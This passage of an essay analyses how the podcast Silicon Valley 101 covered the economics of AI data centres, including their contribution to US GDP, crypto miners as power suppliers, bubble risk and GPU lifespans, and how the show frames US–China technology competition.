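Imports also complicate the 94 percent figure, which counts investment without subtracting them. When an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100, so GDP, which counts only what the country produces, does not change. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), who traced AI through the American national accounts, found that the boom gave demand an outsized boost in the first three quarters of 2025 but contributed less to GDP growth.

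Panday and Gruenwald calculated their 0.5 percentage points by comparing actual GDP with what it would have been if the relevant business spending had kept to its 2011–2022 trend. They counted spending on software and research as well as buildings and equipment, so data centres alone probably account for less.

The episode's title is wrong if it means that the American economy would have stopped growing without data centres, because some of the workers, electricity and capital would have gone to other uses. The description's claim that a few technology companies and financial giants have a disproportionate influence on the economy is better supported. Chen Jing puts expected American spending on AI data centres in 2025 at $520 billion, about 1.7 percent of GDP, and a handful of companies decide how to spend most of it. The outlet also calls this influence "decisive", which is doubtful if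 the boom has made GDP only about half a percent larger.

### Who pays, and where the electricity comes from

Three weeks later, in episode 215, the podcast covered the money and the power supply. Its description describes cryptocurrency miners as a key force that had long gone unnoticed. Miners matter because they already have large sites connected to the grid, while a new data centre can wait years for a connection. "The only place where you can get power and size is the miners," the analyst Brett Knoblauch told Fortune (2025) when CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computers, agreed to buy the miner Core Scientific for $9 billion. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal that October, but other miners, including TeraWulf and Galaxy, were also moving into AI.

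In the description, Silicon Valley 101 also raised the possibility of an investment bubble but did not answer the question there. Chen Jing's column makes a strong case for worry. An ordinary internet service costs almost nothing to run for one more user, whereas a language model has to compute every reply afresh, so more users mean more data centres. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by early October 2025, but its revenue still did not cover its operating costs. The argument assumes that the cost of a reply will stay high, and DeepSeek and Vera Rubin both suggest that it will not.

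According to the notes to the March 2026 episode, a speaker in the part about cloud providers says that GPUs last longer than financial markets assume. This matters to the question of a bubble because a $30,000 chip costs its owner $10,000 a year if it is useful for three years but only $5,000 a year if it lasts six, so a data centre that looked like a bad investment may be profitable. Cloud companies own a great many GPUs and therefore have an interest in saying they last, although they also know better than most people how often the chips fail.

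### A race, a market or a shared risk?

Silicon Valley 101 mostly presents competition between the US and China as commercial. In the description of episode 179, DeepSeek's success leads to "a boom in AI start-ups" and more orders for an American chipmaker. Episode 201 presents OpenAI as "challenging" general-purpose agents, and its tags include Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up had released months earlier. Silicon Valley 101 was already taking this approach before ChatGPT. In May 2020 it compared Uber with its Chinese counterpart Didi, and promoted another episode as a "big contest" between the two countries' influencer industries.

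The notes to the March 2026 episode use the language of racing for companies. They have a heading on data centres "racing for speed", about builders who generate their own electricity and use prefabricated containers to finish sooner. None of these episodes' titles or descriptions presents AGI as something one country must achieve before the other.

Shared risk comes up mainly in economics. The title of the April 2025 episode on tariffs warns that "the old order is collapsing", which would hurt both countries, but it is about trade and manufacturing. An accident with a very capable AI system would also be a problem for both countries, but the outlet did not promote any of these episodes with that idea.

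The outlet has been sceptical of American restrictions on Chinese technology since its first year. In August 2020, when President Trump moved to ban TikTok and WeChat, it asked whether there was really evidence for a ban and answered "not necessarily". The episode's title referred to a court victory over President Obama by Sany, a Chinese machinery maker. A company linked to Sany had won an appeal in 2014 because the government ordered it to sell its American wind farms without showing it the unclassified evidence. Huang made a similar argument in July 2026, when he urged Washington not to ban Chinese open models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described an "all-out panic" at the time over how well these cheap models competed with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Huang's position follows from the reasoning in episode 179, since anyone who runs a free Chinese model still needs chips.

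The outline of the March 2026 episode, an hour about Nvidia's weaknesses, describes advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, as the biggest bottleneck, and one that money cannot quickly remove. It also covers what American data centres can do about the shortage of electricity. A listener commented that China has a large surplus of power while the United States has more trouble. Surprisingly, given the episode's subject, the outline does not mention American controls on selling advanced chips to China.
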